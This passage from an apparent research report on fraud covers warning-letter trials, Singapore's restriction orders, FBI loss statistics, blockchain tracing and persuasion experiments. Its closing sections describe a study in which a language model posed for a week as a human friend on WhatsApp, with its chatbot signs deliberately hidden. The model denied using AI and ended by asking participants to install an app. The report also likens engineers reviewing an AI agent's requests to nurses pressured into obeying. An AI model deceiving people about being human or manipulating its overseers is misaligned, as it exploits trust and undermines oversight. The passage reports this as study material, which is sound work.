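Langton and colleagues tested warning letters on people who had mailed money to fraudsters. Postal inspectors had intercepted the envelopes, and the researchers randomly divided 2,253 of the return addresses into three groups. The first group got nothing. The second got a letter saying that they had paid a mail scam and might receive others, with advice on how to spot them. The third got the same letter and a series of further mailings. Over the next four months, inspectors intercepted new payments from 28.6% of the first group, 26.2% of the second and 23.5% of the third.

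The single letter's 2.4-point difference could easily be chance. The full series cut repeat payment by about five points (p = 0.029), which *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) confirms. About 20 people therefore had to receive the series for one fewer to pay again. *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) gives the relative reduction as 22.4%, but the percentages above work out at 17.9%, the figure in the trial's final report.

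Even these results are uncertain. The third group was still getting mailings for part of the four months, so the effect may fade. Inspectors could not see payments by phone or online. How many people noticed the letter is also unclear, because Langton and colleagues write that about 60% of the survey's respondents remembered it, but their table shows that about a third did and about 60% did not. The trial does establish that nearly a quarter of the people who received official letters about their own payments soon paid again.

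Teaching people before a fraudster reaches them may be easier. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud*, found that short online lessons made American adults less susceptible to fraud for at least three months after a reminder, without making them less willing to invest. The lessons mainly helped financially sophisticated people.

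None of these trials tested a compulsory delay or followed victims of a long romance or investment fraud. Li and Meng (2023), in *How to Combat Cyber Scams?*, registered a trial that would at least use live payments, comparing general, personalised and spoken warnings on a large Chinese payment platform.

### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act lets the police stop victims' payments. Until it took effect on 1 July 2025, they could not prevent a willing transfer even when they knew it was going to a fraudster, according to Dawn's *Singapore anti-scam law allows police to seize bank accounts* (2025). SingaporeLegalAdvice reports that victims sent the money themselves in 86% of scams in the first half of 2024, and describes the Act as a way to protect people who refuse to believe that anyone is deceiving them.

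If police reasonably believe that someone will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw cash for one or borrow for one's benefit, they can order banks to restrict that person's accounts and credit, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025). Abdul Aziz (2025) reports that police may consider what relatives tell them and that the ministry describes an order as a last resort. An order lasts up to 30 days and police can extend it five times, according to MustShareNews' *Police can now restrict bank accounts of likely scam victims* (2025). It could therefore last about six months if each extension is as long as the first order.

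Police had issued only 12 restriction orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). They had lifted one because they thought the person was no longer at risk, two had run out after five extensions, and nine were still in force. We don't know whether the two people whose orders ran out then sent their money.

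Scam losses in Singapore fell by 17.9% in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). A dozen orders can't explain much of that fall, and the police credit other measures, such as directives to Apple, Google and Meta about impersonation scams.

The best argument for overriding a victim is based on what she wants. Ruth wants to invest nearly £49,000 with a friend, and if she knew that the friend didn't exist and the money was going to a stranger, she would want someone to stop her. Other people are affected too. Theseira, an academic quoted in Al Jazeera's *As Scams Soar Singapore Decides To Protect Victims From Themselves*, thinks the right to spend your own money may have to give way if your choices leave you dependent on society or encourage more crime.

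The objection is that competent adults are entitled to risk their own savings, and that the police can be wrong about an odd investment or a partner abroad. A person can appeal, but the police then judge their own mistakes. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025 in force*, the Commissioner of Police has the final say, and the order stays in force during the appeal.

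The argument from what the victim would want would also justify too much if it covered every false belief, since people lose their savings in genuine businesses too. It is strongest when the police can check the disputed fact, such as whether Daniel exists, and much weaker when they merely think the investment is unwise.

An order also restricts its target more than a delayed payment does. Ten of the 12 people had to ask the police for money for daily expenses, and the police approved their requests. Banks said milder restrictions, such as a limit on transfers, would require major changes to their systems, and the government decided not to prioritize them. About 85% of the American mail-fraud victims who answered the question said they would want another alert if they replied to a scam again. That is good evidence that victims accept warnings, but nobody asked them about having their accounts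 frozen.

Britain has put more of its effort into refunds. Since October 2024, its rules have required payment firms to reimburse many victims, up to £85,000 per claim. UK Finance found that victims of romance scams got back 67% of their losses in 2025, up from 63% in 2023. Refunds leave customers free to choose and give banks a reason to look harder at suspicious payments. But a refund doesn't change the victim's mind, so if Ruth still believes in Daniel, she can send him that money too.

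## Statistics on how often fraud succeeds and who loses money

Complaint totals, surveys and traces of cryptocurrency payments help estimate how much money people lose to fraud overall and who loses most of it, although each counts a different group of people. Case files describe single frauds in detail but can't show either.

### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* records 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime. Losses were $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The averages in the table are losses divided by complaints.

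| Type of crime | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Tech support fraud | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| Phishing or spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
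| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,400 |
| All types | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | $20,700 |

Phishing messages imitate a trusted sender to get passwords or other details. They account for 19% of the complaints but only 1% of the losses, perhaps because many people report a fake message without having fallen for it. Investment fraud accounts for 7% of the complaints and 41% of the losses.

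The romance row leaves out much of the money that fraudsters take through friendship and courtship. The FBI describes cryptocurrency investment fraud as a long-term scam that often starts on a dating app or with a text message, a description that fits pig-butchering. The FBI puts losses from this type of fraud at $7.2 billion, nearly eight times the romance total. Ruth's case would probably count as investment fraud.

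Complaints about investment fraud rose by 52% in a year while losses rose by 32%, so the average loss per complaint fell from about $137,000 to $118,500. Fraudsters may have taken less from each victim, or more people with smaller losses may have complained.

### What the "AI-related" label counts

The FBI labels 22,364 of the complaints (about 2%) "AI-related", with losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total). The label depends on what complainants report, and they often don't know whether the fraudster used AI. Among romance frauds, the FBI found a likely link to AI in cases with losses of just over $19 million, or 2% of romance losses. Yet all 34 compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT daily.

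The label may also be too broad, because a complaint about a fake fund that claimed to trade with AI contains AI-related information even if people wrote every message.

Even if every AI-related fraud were labelled correctly, the FBI's total would not measure AI's effect, because that depends on how much fraudsters would have stolen without AI. Suppose Daniel used a model to polish his messages but would have won Ruth over anyway. Her whole £40,000 would count as AI-related, although the model added nothing to the loss. The total would make no distinction between that loss and one from a second fraud that Daniel had time for only because he used a model, which would be entirely due to AI.

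### Allowing for victims who don't report

The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) uses the FBI's figures to estimate what Americans lost in 2025, including unreported losses. Its estimates for total losses, cryptocurrency losses ($80.7 billion) and AI-enabled fraud ($6.3 billion) are each about 7.1 times the FBI's, which suggests that it multiplied all the FBI's figures by the same number. That would assume victims report about 14% of the money they lose, whatever the crime.

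The share of victims who report fraud can differ greatly from the share of total losses that they report. Suppose ten people lose $50,000 each and five report it, while 90 people lose $500 each and nine report it. Fourteen of the 100 victims have reported, but they lost $254,500, or 47% of the $545,000 total. Multiplying the reported sum by 100/14 would give about $1.8 million, more than three times the true loss. If the federation's multiplier is based on the share of victims who report, its estimate could be much too high for the same reason.

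Estimates of the share of fraud victims who report it vary widely. *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?* (Griffin and Mei, 2024) cites Keith Anderson's finding that only 3% of consumer-fraud victims complain to a government agency. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates that scammers victimised 15 million Americans in 2025. The FBI's 452,868 complaints about online fraud equal about 3% of that number, although some came from abroad or from people who had lost nothing. However, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026) found that 9% of adults had lost money or data and 4% had reported a scam to the authorities. If everyone who reported a scam was also a victim, nearly half of victims reported.

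Shame is only part of the reason people do not report scams. In the Gallup survey, 58% of people who had not reported their scam said this was partly because they did not know where to report it.

Surveys can reach these people, but the answers depend heavily on the questions. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025) found that 23% of adults in 42 markets had lost money to scams in a year, and estimated their total losses at $442 billion. In the alliance's 2026 survey, the share was 9%. The alliance changed its method between the two surveys, so fraud probably didn't fall by that much.

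The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Measuring What Matters* explains that some victims had confused the profits a scammer promised with the money they had lost. The new survey asks separately whether people encountered a scam, interacted with the scammer and lost money, and asks anyone with a large loss to confirm the amount. The alliance also discards losses above a household's annual income, unless the person reports debt or gives a convincing explanation. This removes exaggerated answers, but it could also remove a true answer from a pensioner who lost savings worth several years of her income.

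National estimates can be based on very few victims. In France, 129 of the 2,410 people surveyed had lost money. From this, the alliance estimated that 2.9 million French adults had lost money, and it multiplied that number by an average loss of €1,573. The result should be €4.56 billion, but the alliance reports €4.65 billion. Two or three more people with very large losses among the 129 would have changed the estimate far more than that error did.

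### Following the money on the blockchain

A blockchain is a public record of cryptocurrency transfers between addresses, which work like account numbers without names. Griffin and Mei used it to follow money that many victims had never reported losing.

The researchers collected cryptocurrency addresses where fraudsters had told victims to send money, mainly from victims' reports and a research institute's records. After removing inactive and unsuitable addresses, they focused on 4,512 on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. They followed the money through up to five steps until it reached an exchange, a company where people buy and sell cryptocurrency. They stopped early at any address with more than 2,000 transactions, since many unrelated people might be using it.

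Most deposit addresses at an exchange belong to one customer. Griffin and Mei assumed that an address that had received more than $100,000 belonged to the criminals, because fraudsters rarely send victims that much. They then looked for other addresses that seemed to have the same owner and added up all the money that had gone into these accounts, which averaged $27.8 billion a year from 2021 to 2023. When they varied their thresholds, the average ranged from $16.9 billion to $33.8 billion.

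This is the amount that moved through suspicious accounts, which can be more than the amount stolen. If a gang deposits $100,000 at one exchange, withdraws it and deposits it at another, that adds $200,000 to the total. The accounts may also hold money from ransoms and other crimes. But Griffin and Mei knew only some of the fraudsters' addresses, and their main total leaves out Tron, a blockchain that seems to be popular in Southeast Asia. They think their total is more likely to be too low than too high.

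They also traced the money backwards and found that $5.6 billion a year had entered the network from five exchanges that Western customers use. Those customers may have lost less than this, although they call it a lower bound, because some of the money may have come from criminals or from people doing other business with them. The figure does avoid most of the double counting, because few criminals send large sums through Western exchanges.

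Victims reported $4.57 billion of investment fraud to the FBI in 2023, which can be compared with the $5.6 billion found by tracing. If victims had reported only 3% of what they lost, the true figure would be about $152 billion, far more than the tracing found. The comparison is rough, because the FBI counts every method of payment and the $5.6 billion includes customers outside the United States. Still, it suggests that people who lose very large sums report them more often than other victims do, or that the tracing missed most of the money.

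### Convincers in the blockchain data

Griffin and Mei also found that, between 2021 and 2023, the network sent 98,682 payments a year of less than $10,000 each to accounts at exchanges, often in round sums such as $100, $200 or $500. They look like convincers, similar to the £340 Ruth withdrew. Griffin and Mei can't see who received any particular payment, so some may have been wages or a fraudster's own withdrawals.

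About 25,000 accounts a year at Western exchanges received such payments. If each belonged to one victim, and these victims lost the whole $5.6 billion, the average loss would be about $223,000. That is close to the $210,760 average for American victims in a 2022 survey of 550 people by the Global Anti-Scam Organization, a victims' group. The match gives the estimate some support, but it could be a coincidence, since some victims never receive a convincer and others have several accounts. The median loss in the same survey was $100,000, so a few very large losses raised the average to more than twice the median.

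### Revisions and objections

The paper's figures changed between versions. The first version, dated February 2024, reported over 104,000 small payments in its abstract and put the criminals' transaction fees at 0.87% of the money moved. The later version puts the fees at 0.33%. One later abstract reports more than 98,000 small payments a year to exchanges that Western investors commonly use, while another gives 32,000. The full text explains the difference by reporting 98,682 payments to all exchanges, of which 32,685 went to Western ones.

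The first version also had a larger headline total, more than $75 billion over several years. Protos' *Blockchain forensics expert has doubts over $75B ‘pig butchering’ report* describes the objections of Taylor Monahan, a specialist at the cryptocurrency company MetaMask. She suspected that Griffin and Mei had counted money more than once and mistaken brokers and a currency-swapping service for the criminals. She thought the total was too high by "a few orders of magnitude".

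Her objection about double counting is sound, and Griffin and Mei accept that it happens. But an error of three orders of magnitude is hard to believe, because it would leave only $75 million, and about $3.2 billion went directly from exchanges to the addresses they started with. The company Chainalysis estimated $4.6 billion for all cryptocurrency scams in 2023, apparently by counting mainly money that reached known addresses. Griffin owns the firm that developed the tracing software, which gives him an interest in showing that it works.

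### Success per message, per reply and per relationship

A fraudster's success rate depends on which targets are counted. Suppose 40 of the 400 people Daniel wrote to had replied, and he had built relationships with ten of them. Since only Ruth paid, his success rate would be 0.25% per first message, 2.5% per reply and 10% per relationship.

None of the complaint totals or surveys gives a success rate per message, because nobody counted the messages. Koorimannil's records, described in the AP investigation, cover some 50,000 targets in a month but don't show how many paid. The closest figure is a rough upper estimate from the New York deepfake case, that the fraud succeeded against 1.2% to 6.5% of the businesses targeted. The scammers in that case picked employees who could approve large payments, so the rate for a text message to a random number should be far lower.

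Surveys give the best available figures on how often people who reply to a scammer lose money. In the 2026 global survey, 75% of adults had encountered a scam, 35% had interacted with a scammer and 9% had lost money, so about one in four of those who interacted lost money at some point in the year. In the United States, 43% interacted and 9% lost money or data, which is about one in five of those who interacted.

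These are rates per person per year, and the rate per reply must be lower. If each person who interacted with scammers had dealt with ten of them, and each scammer had a 3% chance of success, about a quarter of those people would have lost money. The surveys also include shopping scams, in which a person may interact with the scammer only by paying. One in four is therefore a poor estimate of how often people lose money after answering a message from Daniel.

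The relationship stage matters most for long frauds, but there are no reliable figures for how often it leads to payment. Complaints and victim surveys include many people who trusted a fraudster and paid, but few who trusted one for months and then refused. The closest available figure comes from the seven-day experiment by Gressel and colleagues, which measured compliance with a much smaller request than sending money. Managers of a scam compound could calculate the payment rate from their own records, since they know how many targets they handed over for extraction and how many of them paid.

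### How quickly victims pay

PYMNTS's *Scamming Becomes $422 Billion Business With AI Assistance* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's claim that nearly two-thirds of victims pay within 24 hours of first contact. The article cites the Global Anti-Scam Alliance for its loss total, and the claim closely resembles a figure in the alliance's 2025 report that measures something else.

The alliance asked all 26,817 people who said they had been through a scam how long their most recent one had lasted, from first contact with the scammer to last. For 64% it was over within a day, including 47% for whom it took only minutes. Only 11,447 of the 26,817 had lost money, so the 64% includes people who had a brief exchange with a scammer and lost nothing.

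The answers barely narrow down what share of the people who lost money paid within a day. About 17,160 people had a scam that lasted less than a day, and about 15,370 people lost nothing. If everyone who lost nothing had a scam that short, about 1,790 people paid within a day, or 16% of those who lost money. If the people who lost nothing mostly had longer scams, the share could be close to 100%. Some people in longer scams may also have paid on the first day and stayed in contact afterwards.

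We could learn little about slow scams even from a correct figure for all scams, because shopping scams were the most common type in the survey and a fake shop takes the money at the checkout. Most romance frauds last several months, and the four-day quota in Koorimannil's compound may have covered only the first attachment. Ruth made her first payment, of only £300, after about two months. A fraudster who has to wait that long for a first payment needs to know which targets are worth the time.

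### Who is targeted, who pays and who loses most

People often picture fraud victims as old and easily fooled. Three separate risks can produce that picture. A person's expected loss in a year is roughly

*t* × *p* × *L*,

where *t* is the chance that a fraudster seriously targets her, *p* the chance that she then pays and *L* the amount she loses if she does. Suppose fraudsters target 40% of young adults and 20% of pensioners, and one in ten of each group pays. If the young lose $1,000 and the pensioners $20,000, the expected losses are $40 and $400. The pensioners lose ten times as much although fraudsters target them less often and find them no easier to deceive.

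The FBI's complaints by age show a strong pattern in *L*. The averages below again come from dividing losses by complaints.

| Age | Complaints, all types | Average loss, all types | Sextortion complaints | Average loss, sextortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $2,100 | 11,316 | $115 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $5,000 | 22,061 | $330 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $11,000 | 11,855 | $680 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $18,000 | 7,791 | $835 |
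| 50–59 | 124,820 | $30,000 | 5,139 | $1,200 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $38,000 | 6,121 | $2,400 |

People aged 60 and over filed about a quarter of the complaints that included an age, close to their share of the American population, but accounted for 46% of the losses. Older people usually have more savings to lose. Average losses also rose with age within single types of fraud. Romance victims in their twenties reported losing an average of $13,300, compared with $35,100 for those in their fifties. For investment fraud, the averages were $26,700 and $136,900.

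The age group that complains most varies by type of fraud. People under 30 made more than half of the sextortion complaints in the table. For tech support fraud, in which a caller pretends to fix a computer, people in their twenties made 6% of the complaints, while people who were 60 or over, or who gave no age, made 60%. Fraudsters choose different targets for each scheme, so we can't tell from complaints alone whether an age group was targeted more or paid more readily.

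In the 2025 global survey, 26–27% of younger adults had lost money, compared with 23% of respondents overall. People with more education were also slightly more likely than average to have lost money. The alliance suggests that young people are at greater risk because they shop online and see investment offers on social media. This greater exposure would explain the difference even if they were as careful as older people. However, the differences are small and come from questions the alliance has since replaced, and an online survey misses older people who rarely use the internet.

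Education doesn't seem to protect people from pig-butchering either. Griffin and Mei, citing the Global Anti-Scam Organization's survey, report that victims are typically between 30 and 60 and often well educated, with similar numbers of men and women. This partly reflects whom the fraudsters choose, since they look for people with savings, but it is still good evidence against the idea that only foolish people lose money.

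The alliance makes the opposite point about confidence, but its figures can't show whether overconfident people are easier to deceive. It reports that 73% of adults felt able to recognise a scam and 23% had lost money, but everyone who lost money could have been among the 27% who did not feel confident.

Loneliness is harder to assess as a risk factor than age because fraudsters look for it. Compound workers described sorting targets for signs of loneliness, and Griffin and Mei add illness and divorce. If fraudsters were twice as likely to pursue lonely people as others, and everyone they pursued was equally likely to pay, lonely people would be twice as likely to become victims. A researcher who compared victims with the public might then wrongly conclude that loneliness makes people easier to deceive.

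Questionnaires given after the fraud also can't establish whether loneliness or impulsiveness makes people more likely to pay. A victim who has lost her savings and the person she wrote to every day may well be lonelier than she was before, and she may describe herself as impulsive because she knows how her decision turned out. Researchers would have to measure both traits before the fraudster's first message and also follow the people who refused.

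## Controlled tests of authority, urgency, scarcity and reciprocity

Researchers who run controlled tests know how many people they approached and how many refused, which complaint statistics and case files almost never show. They can also change one feature of a request and see whether more people agree. Psychologists have used such tests to study levers, which are features that make people more likely to agree without making the request more reasonable.

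Four persuasion techniques matter most here. Authority works because people tend to obey someone who seems to have the position to give instructions. Urgency leaves the target too little time to check. Scarcity makes an offer seem rare or about to end. Reciprocity is the feeling of owing something in return for a favour.

### Three overlapping lists

The psychologist Robert Cialdini described six principles of persuasion in *Influence* (1984), drawing on undercover research among salespeople. Two later lists deal with fraud. *The psychology of scams* (2009), written by University of Exeter psychologists for the Office of Fair Trading, the British consumer regulator, drew on interviews with victims and on hundreds of scam letters, emails and websites. *Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2011) derived seven principles from a BBC television series in which Wilson and his colleagues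 played real scams on unsuspecting people, then returned their money.

| Lever | Cialdini | Office of Fair Trading | Stajano and Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Authority | Trust and authority | Social compliance |
| Urgency and scarcity | Scarcity | Scarcity cues, including time limits | Time |
| Reciprocity | Reciprocation | Not a main finding | Kindness (a loose match) |
| Small first steps | Commitment and consistency | Behavioural commitment | Not listed |
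| Other people's example | Social proof | Not a main finding | Herd |

Cialdini's sixth principle is liking. Both fraud lists include strong desires, and Stajano and Wilson add distraction and the victim's own dishonesty. Maurer's con men thought this dishonesty was essential, but Stajano and Wilson's kindness principle covers people who were only trying to help. In one scam, a woman asked strangers to change a tyre, borrowed their keys to warm up in their car, and drove off in it.

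The agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because both later teams knew Cialdini's work. The lists also don't show how much difference each lever makes, so we need experiments to measure that.

### Authority: a doctor on the telephone

In a 1966 study by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling, a man calling himself Dr Smith phoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum daily dose on the label. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Hospital rules forbade telephone orders, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list.

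According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, which was a sugar pill, and a hidden observer stopped them. When researchers described the same situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would refuse. The two groups came from different hospitals and most of the second group were students, so the gap is only a rough measure of how far people overestimate their own resistance.

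About half of the nurses who obeyed had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that any dose a doctor ordered must be safe. Only this second group clearly deferred to the doctor's judgement, while the first had failed to check a label during a routine task. Nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by phone and got annoyed when someone refused.

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the test with a real doctor's name, a familiar drug (Valium) and a chance for the nurses to consult colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose. Because the researchers changed all three conditions at once, we can't tell which of them helped. In a 2020 hospital simulation, 24 of 48 emergency teams followed a senior doctor's incorrect drug order. JoVE, which publishes videos of scientific experiments, cites another study in which nurses who refused such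 orders felt more personally responsible than those who obeyed.

Results vary just as much in Stanley Milgram's experiments from the 1960s, in which volunteers believed they were giving another person electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions with 740 participants and found that 43.6% continued to the maximum of 450 volts. The rate depended on how legitimate the experimenter seemed and how far away he was, among other things. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that 36 of 40 people in one group went as far as 150 volts. Authority clearly works, but it has no standard compliance rate that we could apply to a fraud.

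### Urgency and scarcity

In a 1970s experiment, a researcher asked people at a photocopier to let her go first. When she had five pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said only that she had to make copies, which explained nothing. When she had 20 pages, 24% agreed if she gave no reason, 24% if she gave the empty one, and 42% if she said she was in a rush. Urgency therefore worked better than an empty reason only when the favour was larger, and most people still refused the larger favour.

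The researchers divided 120 people among six versions, so each percentage comes from about 20 people. A later partial replication found that the content of the reason could matter for small favours too. In the original study, the researcher claimed to be in a hurry herself, whereas a fraudster more often gives the target a deadline, with a loss for missing it.

The classic scarcity experiment is further from fraud, because it measured only opinions about biscuits. In 1975 Stephen Worchel and colleagues gave students a biscuit from a jar that held either two or ten. The students rated the biscuits as more desirable when there were only two, but not as better tasting. Later marketing studies have found similar effects, which vary with the product and the kind of shortage.

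### Favours and small first requests

Dennis Regan tested reciprocity in 1971 by having an accomplice bring some students an unrequested soft drink. The accomplice later asked all the students to buy raffle tickets, and those given a drink bought about twice as many as the others. They seem to have acted more out of obligation than because they liked him. In a 1997 experiment by Jerry Burger and colleagues, a free drink made students more willing to help soon afterwards, but the effect had largely disappeared a week later.

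Daniel can avoid that problem because his favours take him almost no effort and he can repeat them every day. When he asks Ruth about her sister's operation, she may feel she owes him some attention in return. But nobody has shown that months of small kindnesses make people feel obliged enough to hand over their savings.

The persuasion technique closest to slow trust-building is foot-in-the-door, in which someone makes a small request first and a larger one later. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first experiments on it in 1966. They phoned women in California and asked a few questions about household soap. Three days later, they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house listing every product in it. Of the 36 women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of another 36 who had heard only the large request.

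In Freedman and Fraser's second experiment, people agreed to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, 76% of them agreed to have a large, ugly sign on the same subject in front of their house, compared with 17% of people who had received no earlier request. A different person made the second request, so trust in the first person cannot explain the result. The researchers thought that people who agree to something small start to see themselves as the sort of person who agrees.

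The foot-in-the-door technique often fails. Three experiments that used it to recruit blood donors found no effect on promises to donate or on actual donations, and reviews of later research have found a small average effect. When Daniel asks Ruth to put in £300, the step may change how she sees herself, as agreeing to display a tiny sign may have done for Freedman and Fraser's subjects. But it also lets him pay her a convincer, a small early return meant to persuade her to put in more.

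### Simulated scams by letter and telephone

The Exeter psychologists posted 10,000 imitation prize letters, each with a questionnaire. The letters came in eight versions, which varied in whether the prize was large or moderate, whether they had official-looking symbols, and whether they appealed to strong desires. The plainest version got the most replies, 148 from about 1,250 letters (12%), and the other seven got between 109 and 128 each. These differences could easily be due to chance.

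This is a reason not to assume that persuasion tactics work just because scammers use them. But it is only weak evidence that they fail, because replying meant returning a research questionnaire rather than sending money. Half of the recipients saw at once that the letter was research, and the others found out only when they opened the imitation scam. Among those who knew at once, people who received the large-prize version said they were more likely to respond to such an offer. Prize size made no overall difference among those who found out later, whose answers were probably closer to how people react to real scam mail.

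In both groups, people who had responded to a scam before said they were more likely to do so again, and this history predicted their answers better than the content of the letter did. The Office of Fair Trading report estimates that 10% to 20% of the population is especially open to this kind of persuasion. In its questionnaires, victims' response to authority was no more distinctive than their response to other persuasion techniques.

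In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) ran a test much closer to a real fraud. They invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" and contacted 644 people in the Chicago area, whose average age was nearly 86. Letters, emails and phone calls warned of suspicious activity on a file linked to their pensions and health insurance. A live agent then tried twice to phone each person and ask for personal information.

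| Response | People | Share of all 644 | Share of the 203 who spoke to an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never answered or called back | 441 | 68.5% | – |
| Spoke to an agent but was sceptical | 97 | 15.1% | 48% |
| Engaged without scepticism | 106 | 16.4% | 52% |

Most of the 441 people in the first row missed two calls, so they can't be counted as having resisted the scam. Slightly more than half of those who talked to an agent raised no doubts. About 12% of all 644 people gave or confirmed personal information, and nearly 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Yu and colleagues think a real agency's name would have worked better than an invented one. But everyone heard the same story, so the test can't show how much the official name contributed.

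The participants belonged to a long-running health study that assesses them every year, so the researchers did not have to rely on victims describing themselves after a loss. Loneliness was almost the same in all three groups, though it may still matter in a romance fraud, where the fraudster offers company for months. About 4% of the sceptical group had dementia, compared with 14% of each other group. After the researchers excluded people with dementia, the unsceptical group still knew the least about scams, but the differences in general thinking ability and financial knowledge were no longer clear.

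### Phishing trials at work

In 2023 UC San Diego Health, an American hospital group, sent its staff a simulated phishing email in each of eight months. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results for 19,789 employees. Employees failed if they clicked the link. The hospital group had randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training or to none, and those in the training groups saw a lesson whenever they failed.

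The wording mattered much more than the training. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 18.6% for a parking or traffic ticket, 27.7% for a new dress code and 30.8% for a change to holiday policy. People may have learnt to distrust alarms about their accounts but be less suspicious of routine notices from the personnel department. The messages differed in too many ways to test that explanation, and only 7.6% clicked on one about enrolling for benefits.

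Trained employees failed 1.7 percentage points less often on average. If an attacker emails 20 people who each independently have a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 88%. Lowering each person's chance to 8.3% reduces the chance of at least one click only to 82%.

One reason for the small effect is that staff who avoided the link got no lesson, although most employees eventually failed. Another is that more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later message, but perhaps careful people were also more likely to finish the lesson. The time since an employee's last compulsory annual security course made no clear difference.

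Earlier studies of training had mixed results. Several found large benefits but had no untrained group for comparison, so the improvement could have come from easier emails later on. In the largest previous trial, which followed 14,000 employees for 15 months, trained staff failed more often than untrained staff. The same team later found a small benefit from training, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing worked just as well.

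The share of San Diego staff who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after eight months. An attacker who can keep trying without being reported will therefore fool many people who ignored his first message, even if he has built no trust with them.

### How the levers work together

Suppose Priya, who pays the builder's invoices, gets a call from a man claiming to work in her bank's fraud department. He says he has just blocked a £9,000 payment that she did not make. He asks her to confirm her name and the company's address. Then he tells her that criminals still have access to the account and that she has ten minutes to move the remaining money to a safe account.

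Priya could hang up and call the bank on a number she trusts, but the deadline makes that seem dangerous. The caller claims to be from the fraud department, where she would normally turn for advice, so she has an excuse not to check. She also thinks he has just saved her £9,000, so it would feel rude to suspect him. By then she has already followed two small instructions. Fake police officers in digital arrest scams combine authority and urgency in much the same way.

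Hofling's caller also combined tactics. He was a doctor, he was in a hurry, and he offered to take care of the paperwork, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 21 nurses' compliance. Fully separating the effects of authority, urgency and reciprocity would take eight versions of the same request, one for each combination. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,095 people per group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. With groups of that size, comparing all eight versions with one another would take nearly 17,000 people.

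### From minutes to months

Most of these tests lasted only minutes. Freedman and Fraser waited two weeks between requests but had no contact with participants in between. The San Diego trial lasted eight months, but each email came from a new sender who had no relationship with the recipient. Months of contact could help or hurt the fraudster, since the target gets more reasons to trust him but also more chances to catch him in a lie.

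The stakes in these experiments were also low, for ethical reasons. In the photocopier study, agreement to a request made without a reason fell from 60% to 24% when the favour grew from five pages to 20. Compliance rates from tests with raffle tickets or garden signs are therefore a poor guide to how many people would send a fraudster £40,000.

The conditions under which people refused may carry over to AI manipulation better than the percentages. Rank and Jacobson's nurses knew the drug and could ask a colleague, while Hofling's had never heard of Astroten and had a stranger hurrying them. An engineer reviewing an AI agent's request would be like Rank and Jacobson's nurses if he understood the code and could consult someone else. If he couldn't follow the agent's explanation and a deadline was close, he would be much like Hofling's nurses.

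## Experiments with language models in long deceptive conversations

Gressel and colleagues gave volunteers a week to get to know two partners, a person and a language model claiming to be one, before each partner asked them for a favour. Most controlled tests of compliance involve only a single request from a stranger. Other researchers have used models to pose as victims in conversations with scammers, who had reason to watch for fakes. Some of those conversations lasted for months.

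### A week on WhatsApp

The 22 people who finished the experiment came from a university community and its networks, and most had a degree. They believed the study was about how people form relationships online. They agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each of two text-only WhatsApp chats, and nobody told them that one of their chat partners was software.

The human partners came from the same university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal work. They and the model followed similar plans. The researchers had based these on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats but limited them to friendship. The model's character began with small talk. On the fourth day it claimed to have a fever, which drew sympathy, and on the fifth it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app. On the seventh day it asked the participant to download and review the app.

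A chatbot normally answers at once, in polished paragraphs, and never writes first. To hide these signs, Gressel and colleagues added software that kept notes on earlier days, slowed the replies, took the character offline at night and sometimes restarted a quiet chat. The agent still made mistakes, such as losing track of a participant's name or introducing itself twice, but participants accepted ordinary excuses about being forgetful. When one participant asked the character whether he was using AI to answer, the character said he was typing between work projects, and the participant believed him.

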